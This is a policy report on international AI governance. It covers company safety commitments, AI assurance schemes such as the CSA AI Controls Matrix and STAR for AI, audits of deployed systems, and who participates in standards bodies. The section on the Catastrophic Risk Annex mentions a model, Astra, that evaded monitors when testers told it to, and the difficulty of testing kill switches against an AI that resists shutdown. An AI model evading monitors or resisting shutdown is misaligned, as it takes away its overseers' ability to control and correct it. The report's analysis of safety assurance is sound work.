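Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. The commitments are general promises about how to manage AI and set no threshold at which a company must stop. But the signatories include important developers that had not signed at Seoul, so counting only the Seoul signatories understates how many Chinese companies have made a public safety promise.

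The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, made at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, have a different purpose. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the summits' focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's real-world effects at the New Delhi summit. Companies agreed to study how people use AI and to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They also agreed to evaluate AI in more languages and local contexts.

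Fortune (2026) described both commitments as voluntary. The participants were global frontier developers and Indian companies, including Sarvam and Soket. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the initiative put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The initiative included companies that are not on the Seoul list, but it asked them for evidence about jobs and languages, which they can supply without delaying a model.

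### Risks inside and outside the frameworks

The company frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI that accelerates AI research, and AI that escapes human control. The Frontier Model Forum also concentrates on weapons and advanced cyber threats. Companies still disagree about which risks to include. Google tracks "harmful manipulation", meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause large-scale harm, although it calls this threshold exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

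Safety frameworks mostly don't cover harms that are small for each person or build up slowly. If a chatbot wrongly told thousands of borrowers that they could pause their mortgage payments, many might lose their homes, but people could still correct the error and compensate the victims. The same is true of a credit model that unfairly rejects women. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they handle less extreme harms through other policies and research, and the Seoul signatories also promised to prioritise research on risks to society. But the firm commitments on thresholds and halts apply only to severe risks. Banks, regulators and courts have to deal with much of the rest.

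This narrow scope is reasonable, because a company could not halt development over every possible harm, and a framework that tried to cover everything would probably be vague. But people may wrongly take "safety framework" to mean that a company has agreed to limits on all the serious harm its models might do.

### Who needs to sign

The usual defence of these short lists of signatories is that only companies able to build frontier models need to sign. This is largely right about the commitments themselves, because only the developer can test a model before release, protect it from theft or stop training it. A lender in Nairobi, for example, does not train such models, so its signature would add nothing.

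But the defence works only if nearly all the companies that build the most capable models sign and then keep their promises. Google and Anthropic both argue that some protections have limited value unless the whole industry adopts them. By that standard, the Seoul commitments had a serious gap in December 2025, when eight signatories had no framework. More signatures from companies that cannot build such models would not have closed it.

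The objection is that people everywhere bear the risk. If someone used a model to attack a widely used browser, bank customers in Nairobi and Paris would both be exposed. Deciding how much of that risk to accept is partly a question of values, and software engineers have no special authority on those. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of ..." in damage. Kenya's economy produces well under 200 billion dollars a year, so an attack could ruin it without reaching the financial threshold.

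The Seoul text gives Kenya little opportunity to raise this. Companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Eleven signatories are headquartered in the United States and none in Kenya. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", the public and other outsiders are involved.

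Consulting more countries might not change every threshold. Kenyans and Californians presumably want equally strong protection against an engineered pandemic, but they might disagree more about how to measure economic damage or which banks should be first to use a model like Astra to find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI could ask Kenya's central bank about both questions without giving it the power to stop a training run.

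## Assurance: how a claim of compliance is checked

OpenAI's own leaders decided that Astra was safe enough to release. A bank that buys a chatbot will find that judgment harder to make, because it did not build the system and usually cannot inspect the model. If the supplier claims that its AI is secure, the bank needs to know who checked and what they looked at.

People who work in assurance classify checks by the checker's ties to the company. In a first-party assessment, the supplier examines its own chatbot. In a second-party assessment, the examiner works for the supplier or its customer, as when the bank pays a consultant to attack the chatbot. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of both. The industry usually calls certifiers third parties even though the companies they audit pay them. Accreditation is supposed to keep the fee from affecting the verdict.

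Independence doesn't guarantee a useful check. An independent auditor who reads the supplier's policies may learn less about the chatbot than an engineer at the supplier who tries to make it leak a customer's balance.

### The AI Controls Matrix

Checking a claim of security requires a list of what the claim should cover. The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, released such a list, the AI Controls Matrix, in July 2025. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes it as a free catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The Alliance built the matrix on an older one for cloud services, so many of the objectives would suit any online business. The model security domain is new and covers threats such as prompt injection and unauthorised access to models.

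Each objective has labels for the part of the system it concerns, the stage of the system's life, the threats it addresses and who is responsible for it. The last label matters because a bank's chatbot may involve one company that runs the data centre, another that trained the model and a third that built the application. If the chatbot leaks a customer's balance, each company can blame the others unless they agreed beforehand who would limit what the chatbot could access.

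Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported the release of version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix on 26 June 2026. This version has 247 objectives in the same number of domains as before. It comes with a 320-question questionnaire and guidelines for auditors on verifying each control.

In July, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compared the matrix's 247 objectives with other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of them, partly covers 97 and omits 5. The EU's AI Act fully covers only 50 and omits 85. Bregkou's explanation, that the Act does not prescribe security for infrastructure such as data centres, is reasonable.

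These comparisons show which of the Alliance's controls appear in the Act, but not which of the Act's duties are missing from the matrix, so a supplier cannot infer from them that meeting all 247 objectives would satisfy the law. Catteddu promised the reverse comparisons in 2025.

### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Alliance's programme for showing that a company meets the matrix's requirements. It has two levels, and the Alliance publishes the results in an online registry. The table is based on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

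| Level | What the company provides | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Answers to the AI questionnaire | Nobody outside the company | The answers |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | Answers to the AI questionnaire | The Alliance's grading software | The answers and the badge |
| Level 2 | Answers to the AI questionnaire, plus an outside audit | The grading software and an auditor | The answers, the badges and other submitted documents |

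A Level 1 listing relies on the supplier's own answers, but they are public, so the bank can compare them with other suppliers' answers. A supplier that lies in them risks being caught.

Valid-AI-ted, the grading software, uses AI to assess the answers for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity", according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). A supplier could clearly and completely describe an access restriction that does not work. The public also learns little about failed attempts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that when the Alliance introduced the software for cloud services, it sent the scores privately to the company. Companies outside the Alliance could correct their answers and resubmit up to ten times, and members could do so without limit.

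Level 2 has changed a good deal since it began in November 2025. At first, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a passing score from the software that graded its answers, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). For the certificate, an auditor examined how the company managed AI, but no outsider had to check that the controls in the questionnaire answers existed. A company could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and set dates for fixing them. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach the level.

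The Alliance then tightened the rules. In March 2026 it published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which covers certifiers that assess the matrix's controls during an ISO audit. Its October *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor rather than the company to submit a Level 2 certification. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, reported the launch of the third-party-verified version on 12 November.

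Companies can now base a listing on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certificate for the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001, both certificates, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. A Level 2 listing from December 2025 rests on weaker evidence than a new one, so the bank should check a listing's date and route.

The number of companies with a STAR for AI listing is hard to find. The Alliance's programme page gives no total. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* described Andesite AI as only the third company in the world to reach Level 2, on 28 January 2026, but that count is old and comes from a minor outlet. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program for AI* cites a registry of more than 3,400 assessments, but these cover cloud providers. Some small firms outside North America and Europe have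 listed self-assessments for AI, including Responsible AI Solutions, a Singapore start-up that joined in August 2026.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 chain

A company gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier, which in turn is accredited by an accreditation body, and the three are often in different countries.

In April 2026, for example, the British certifier BSI (2026) announced that it had certified Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy. BSI holds accreditation from ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. Sekuro's certificate therefore depends on organisations in three other countries.

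Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) that this pattern is typical. They write that almost all the accreditation bodies, certifiers and certified organisations are in the Global North, and that India's national accreditation body has only recently begun to prepare for this kind of certification. They give no figures for the certificates, so the size of the imbalance is unclear.

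The certifier audits the company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. When BSI audited a company called Accelleo, for example, it assessed governance, risk management and project delivery. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says ISO/IEC 42001 shows that "the management system exists", and presents the matrix as a way to add specific controls.

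Suppose the chatbot supplier has a rule that staff must try 200 customer questions before each release. The auditor can confirm from the records that staff did so. But if none of the 200 questions concerns missed mortgage payments, the chatbot may still tell a borrower that payments can pause for six months. The supplier would have followed its procedure and could keep its certificate.

Management is still worth auditing because a supplier may change its model several times a year, and a test of the March version may not hold for the June one. A company with a working procedure has some chance of catching new faults in every version. The bank can reasonably take the certificate as a sign that somebody at the supplier is responsible for finding and fixing errors, but not that the chatbot makes few of them.

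An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, even when that company builds frontier models. Anthropic had posted its certificate in the STAR registry by October 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), but the certificate does not show whether Anthropic's model Claude will refuse a particular dangerous request.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

On 29 April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that it would extend its matrix to some of the extreme risks that AI developers' safety frameworks address. The extension, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, is a project of the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* reported that the annex's scenarios include loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems and other large-scale, irreversible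 harm to society. According to the article, the announcement did not include the text of specific controls.

The Alliance wants controls that an independent assessor can test. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives examples: an assessor could try to bypass a step that requires human approval, or check that a kill switch works under pressure. It also sets out a schedule:

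| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Turn risk scenarios into controls and decide what evidence each needs |
| October to December 2026 | Develop tests, including tests of whether attackers can get around the controls |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI laboratories, other companies and cloud providers, and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries and a report on the state of such controls |

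In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described the work in three phases instead: writing the controls, having experts stress-test them, and trying them in pilot audits. The project page still lists December 2027 as the target completion date.

A kill switch test is useful, but it shows only that the switch stopped the system on the day of the test. It is much harder to establish whether the switch would stop a more capable system that was trying to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to, so the Annex will need tests in which the AI works against the controls. Assessors also cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a passing score was a reliable sign of safety.

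Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* lists Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, as the founding benefactor. It gives no amount and describes the research as independent and non-commercial. With a grant, the Alliance does not have to ask AI laboratories to pay for the rules that auditors will judge them by. But the grant also influenced which risks would get auditable controls first, since a funder more worried about unfair loan refusals might have paid for a different annex.

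### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026 two frontier developers gave outside evaluators much closer access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

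OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can probably learn far more about a model than an ISO auditor can. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot turn the examiner away. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and a reader of its reports cannot see what Anthropic redacted. Still, a company that gives up its veto makes it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding.

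The evaluators come from the same few places as the developers. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Apollo Research started in London. They study the developers' models, but not every product that other companies build with them. If a lender in Nairobi uses one of these models to help assess loan applications, METR's work at Anthropic will not show whether the lender wrongly rejects applicants.

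### What an audit of a deployed system can find

Answering that question requires auditing the system where it is in use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* describes several such audits by Eticas, which sells AI audits and whose non-profit arm published the paper. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper urges funders to require independent evaluations, which could bring Eticas more work.

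In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a child-welfare system in a Latin American country that it does not name. The system drew on data about 3.9 million children and produced monthly lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas. It suggested an alert for children whose estimated risk was in roughly the top 5 percent.

The system's headline score, the area under the ROC curve, was 0.94. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom the authorities later separated from their family as higher risk than a randomly chosen child whom they did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

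A caseworker, however, gets a list with a cut-off rather than comparing pairs of children. At that cut-off, the model detected 73 percent of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

A rough calculation shows how both numbers can be true. About 3 in 1,000 children entered a programme that separated them from their families, so a group of 100,000 would include about 300. If the system flagged the top 5 percent, its list of 5,000 children would include 219 of the 300 and miss 81. More than 4,700 children on the list would not go on to be separated, though some of them might still need help.

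This is much better than chance, since a random list of 5,000 would include only about 15 of the 300. The model could help decide whom to visit first, but a caseworker who hears "94 percent accurate" may feel safe ignoring a child who is not on the list.

The 0.94 score compares pairs of children and does not depend on how many there are of each kind. Strictly speaking, the rarity of separation therefore does not inflate it, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it does. Their better objection is that the score covers every possible cut-off, while the childhood offices use only one.

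The audit also found faults that neither number would reveal:

- **The wrong target.** The model predicted separation from the family because that was the outcome it could predict best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, and the 73 percent does not count them as missed.
- **Children outside the data.** The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and testing data, but the system scored them anyway.
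- **Bias after removing a variable.** The developers had excluded indigenous status from the model, yet indigenous children still received higher risk scores. The exclusion mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

A supplier could have truthfully reported the 0.94 in a self-assessment, and an ISO auditor could have confirmed that the developers measured performance and kept records. Finding out which children the system missed required someone who had its data and a reason to doubt the target.

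The institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never published it, so outsiders cannot check Eticas's figures. Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on its advice.

By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published the full text of Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, so anyone choosing a similar system can read it. Robot Laura predicts which hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9 percent of the men it flagged but only 39.3 percent of the women. It also missed a disproportionate share of the women in that age group who deteriorated.

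### Counting audits

Few such audits are public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty second- and third-party audits and assessments published over the past decade in the regions they call the Global South: Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Roughly ten to fifteen met their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and they attribute the gap mainly to a lack of funding.

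The total depends heavily on which assessments are counted. GobLab, a group at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published summaries. Eticas itself carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The total stays below twenty only if these two groups are left out or counted as a few cases. The paper also applies its categories inconsistently, calling the Robot Laura audit "second-party" in one place and "third-party" in another.

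Galdon Clavell and Magaard set their count beside a 2024 British government study, which identified 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the United Kingdom. The two numbers measure different things. The British study counted firms at one point in time, including firms that sell assurance tools or advice and any that have never published an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted reports published over ten years, so an auditor in Chile whose clients keep every report secret would not add to their total.

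The difference matters because much assurance work is never published, and many people in the field do not audit. Two of Eticas's three full audits in Latin America remain unreleased. The paper cites a survey of the auditing field in which only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. Publication can be rare in rich places too. New York City requires audits of certain hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published one, according to research the paper cites.

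A fair comparison would be between the number of suppliers in the United Kingdom and in countries such as India and Brazil, or between the number of audits published in each. The paper makes neither comparison. The British figure is good evidence that the United Kingdom has a large assurance industry, but not that British systems receive hundreds of times as much scrutiny.

Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, though they often could not tell which were still in use. Most of these algorithms have no public assessment that an affected family could read, even counting all of GobLab's assessments and the handful of other audits published in the region.

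## What it means to take part, and how to count it

The people who write AI frameworks are hard to count because they take part in very different ways. One member of a drafting group may write a whole chapter while another never opens the document, yet each counts as one participant on a membership list.

### Presence, voice and influence

Suppose a security engineer at a Nairobi bank joins a group writing advice on prompt injection. In its draft, the group recommends that banks test their chatbots with hostile instructions in English, but many of her bank's customers write in Swahili.

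Her membership gives her presence, which means being a member or attending meetings. If she proposes testing in every language the chatbot accepts, she also has voice, which means contributing text, comments or votes. She has influence only if she changes the final document, for example if the published advice includes those tests because she proposed them.

| | What to count | What the count misses |
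|---|---|---|
| Presence | Names on membership and attendance lists | Whether members do anything |
| Voice | Comments, proposed edits, drafts and votes | Conversations outside the record, and whether anyone acted on a comment |
| Influence | Changes in the final text that trace back to a contribution | Bad clauses that someone kept out |

Influence is the hardest to establish. Even if the final advice includes tests in Swahili, another member might have proposed them anyway. To judge the engineer's influence, a researcher would need successive drafts, a record of who proposed what, and ideally the group's reasons for each change.

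Open projects publish much of this material. Anyone can look up on GitHub who proposed a change to the AI Exchange and whether the editors accepted it. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work, so the public cannot see who suggested which sentence.

### The AI Exchange's contributor list

On 29 November 2026 the OWASP AI Exchange credited 83 people from 25 countries, with a short note on what most of them did. Seventeen of them had reviewed the draft EU security standard that summer. Sorting the entries by country gives these totals:

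| Country given | All contributors | Reviewers of the EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 9 |
| Europe (15 countries) | 24 | 6 |
| India | 3 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 2 | 0 |
| Turkey | 2 | 0 |
| Australia, Brazil, Israel, Japan, United Arab Emirates | 1 each | 0 |
| None given | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 17 |

The United States and Europe account for 51 of the 65 people whose country is known, or 78 percent. If the 18 people whose country is unknown all lived elsewhere, the share would be 61 percent, still a majority. If they all lived in the United States or Europe, it would be 83 percent. Nobody on the list gives China as their country.

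These counts are based on where people live, not where they come from. An engineer who grew up in Lagos and now works in Texas counts as American, even if she knows Nigerian banks well. The list therefore cannot show how many contributors know first-hand how people use AI in poorer countries, and the number could be higher than the table suggests.

The entries also represent very different amounts of work. One person updated some references, another improved the design of the page for contributors, and a third did "massive editor work" on the controls. One entry is for a Greek contributor "and team", so the 83 names stand for more than 83 people. The list is cumulative and includes someone who helped lead the project only during part of 2024. Many authors are probably missing from the list, since the project says its authors' group has more than 170 people.

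Still, the notes make this list better evidence that people had a say than a bare list of members would be. One of the two Nigerian reviewers also made editorial fixes throughout the Exchange. The two people in Singapore, who work for the same company, receive credit for "cultural sensitivity and global comparison". But the list doesn't record what the 17 reviewers proposed or whether the European committee changed a clause in response. The project's three current leaders live in the Netherlands, the United States and Germany.

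About 50 entries name an employer or the contributor's own business. Seven of these are universities or research laboratories, and nearly all the others are companies, including the banks Capital One, BNP Paribas and UBS. None is recognisably a consumer group, a trade union or a human rights organisation. Their absence may matter little for a catalogue of attacks, since a consumer group, for example, is unlikely to know a better way to block them.

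### Companies and civil society on the European committee

Participation matters more for the standards that support the EU's AI Act, because some of them involve value judgments. If a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects more women than men, engineers can measure the gap, but engineering expertise isn't enough to decide how large a gap is acceptable. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret human rights.

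In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a study of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. The committee does not publish its membership, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned it, and added people whom others' posts or online profiles described as members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people in this way:

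| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, which is roughly as many as came from civil society. The study's claim that "Big Tech" dominates the committee rests more on its interviews than on these numbers, which alone do not establish it.

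The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the committee's registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share of corporations and consultancies could be from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the missing 57 were. According to the study, there is no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a seat on it, because it can win them clients, so they may well be overrepresented in the sample.

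The study's figures for national committees are firmer, because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gave the corporate share as 56 percent in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands. These committees decide how their countries vote on European standards, so their membership arguably matters more than JTC 21's.

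### Two incompatible answers

In its January 2025 response, the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of technical standards and noted that civil society was better represented than in other product-safety work. A year later, however, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, run by a task group within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

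The Commission did not say how many experts had answered, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot use. Both counts could be right. Corporations alone made up only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and business had a majority only when the 24 consultants were included. If the consultants had called themselves independent, the same sample would have had a non-business majority.

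The Commission could not easily check either, because the platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them or, for consultants, who their clients are. A German consultant working for an American company appears only as an expert from the German standards body.

CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. They explained their confidentiality rules and pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had gone further than usual to inform people about the AI work, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. These help outsiders follow the work but don't show which companies the experts work for.

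### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. The Ombudswoman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect a list of the committee's members and their affiliations.

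The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect, so the public interest in seeing them and the minutes does not override CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to barring experts who work for those companies, but naming the experts' employers would exclude nobody.

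In her April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of their standards and efforts to involve more of civil society. She only suggested, rather than formally recommended, more openness. Her decision concerned the Commission's conduct and does not establish how many of the committee's experts work for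 industry.

### From a seat to a changed text

Even a precise membership list would show little about who does the work. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards, although such committees can have more than a hundred members. If those five all work for large companies, industry alone would write the text, even on a committee with equal numbers from industry and civil society.

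*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, found a similar imbalance. Large companies' experts tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. An expert working alone can't attend every meeting and has to choose between them.

Attendance figures have the same weakness. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Japan and Canada sent observers. Standards bodies from 34 countries can vote on European standards, so about a dozen of those countries apparently had nobody there.

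Four EU-funded organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, have a right under EU law to take part, but no vote. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* argues more generally that large corporations can dominate because consultation under the Act is not binding. But the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a group's leader can shape its discussions in ways that many voting members cannot. According to the Commission, the environmental coalition appears to follow the work without joining technical discussions.

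The best-documented case of influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. According to an expert on both the European and the international committee, American participants and large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. Other experts objected that the standard deals with an organisation's processes, while the Act deals with products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year before they agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary.

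The Commission also said that ISO's standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert feared that ISO's definition would let companies weigh people's rights against profit. A lender might then treat unfairly rejecting an applicant mainly as a threat to its own reputation, and accept the risk if complaints were rare.

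The companies' numbers did not decide this dispute. Commission officials had no vote but had considerable influence, because the Commission could refuse to cite the result. The companies probably still shaped much of the committee's other work. More than a third of the European standards in development closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor had one from a company.

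Someone who writes the starting text of a standard can influence it without submitting many comments later. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standardisation, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and that a company can respond with its internal policy and "set the frame". In a count of comments on the later draft, most of the activity would appear to come from the people trying to change that policy.

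### Three hard cases

Suppose an American cloud company employs an engineer in Nairobi, and she joins a drafting group. A useful count would record both that she lives in Kenya and that her employer is American, because she may know how Kenyan customers use chatbots, but her manager in Seattle may decide what she can propose.

Similarly, a multinational in Europe can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described realising that people from seven countries who were making much the same point "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require delegation leaders to present their national committee's agreed position, but they can still choose what to emphasise.

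If the Nairobi engineer could not submit a comment that her employer disliked, she adds to Kenya's presence, but the voice is mostly her employer's. Her comments might still help Kenyan bank customers, since the company presumably also wants its chatbots to work in Swahili.

A map of member countries would use the same colour for a national body that never comments and one that sends fifty comments on every draft. The first body's silence could mean that it agrees with the text, that nobody had time to read it, or that it joined mainly to obtain the documents. Several years of comments and votes would help distinguish these explanations, but a single ballot would not.

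If the body votes without commenting, it still has some say, and its vote could decide a close ballot. But a vote on a finished draft usually comes too late to add a new risk. If nobody has mentioned attacks in Swahili by then, the body can approve or oppose the draft, but the drafters won't learn from its vote what is missing.

The AI Exchange is an open project run in English. A bank employee in Nairobi can propose a change to it without paying a fee or finding a national body to appoint her, so it is much easier for her to take part than in a formal committee. But she has voice only once she proposes something, and until then the project has no participant from her bank, however open it is. An article in The European Files blurs this distinction between the opportunity to speak and voice when it says that the European process ensures that all stakeholders "have a voice".

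Working in English also affects who makes proposals. An engineer might fully understand an attack in Swahili but be reluctant to defend her analysis in English before strangers. AI translation makes this easier, but the AI Exchange requires contributors to disclose material AI assistance, and some may worry that editors will take a proposal with that disclosure less seriously.

GitHub's records would also be incomplete, because the project's authors discuss the text in a closed Slack channel too. But they would allow a better count than the list of contributors does. If forty people in Kenya each proposed a change and the editors accepted two, the list might show only two Kenyans. A researcher who also counted the rejected proposals would find forty people with voice, and could read the other 38 proposals to see whether the editors had good reasons to reject them.

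## Which regions are absent from which initiatives

Most initiatives publish only a list of member countries, companies or people. These lists show little about who shaped the text, but they are useful for identifying absences, because a country with no participants rarely contributes to the text.

### Governments

The most quoted figure on absence comes from an expert group that the UN formed in 2023. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none. The initiatives were:

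- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

A country counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the document, so belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The advisory body left out regional agreements and the UN's own documents, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

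| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Exactly seven countries were party to every initiative, but that number means little because one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, which only the seven G7 countries could be party to. Two other countries were party to six initiatives, which must be all the rest, so without the G7 statement nine countries would have been party to every initiative.

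The figure of 118 is more robust, because it would be the same without the G7 statement. But the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so the 118 countries have a much smaller share of the world's population than of its countries. The choice of sample also suited the advisory body, which was recommending a larger role for the UN. Still, there was a good reason to leave out UN documents. Nearly every country takes part in the UN, so including them would have hidden the differences between regions.

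The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months. Dias was still citing the count in 2026, after several newer initiatives had drawn in more countries. In February 2026, 88 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026). Only 75 countries had been party to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least a dozen or so of the New Delhi signatories must have come from the 118. Adding this declaration to the sample would reduce the 118 to about 105 or fewer.

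The UN then held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. At an expert discussion later that month, some participants called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A 40-member UN scientific panel, drawn from all five UN regions, has a three-year term.

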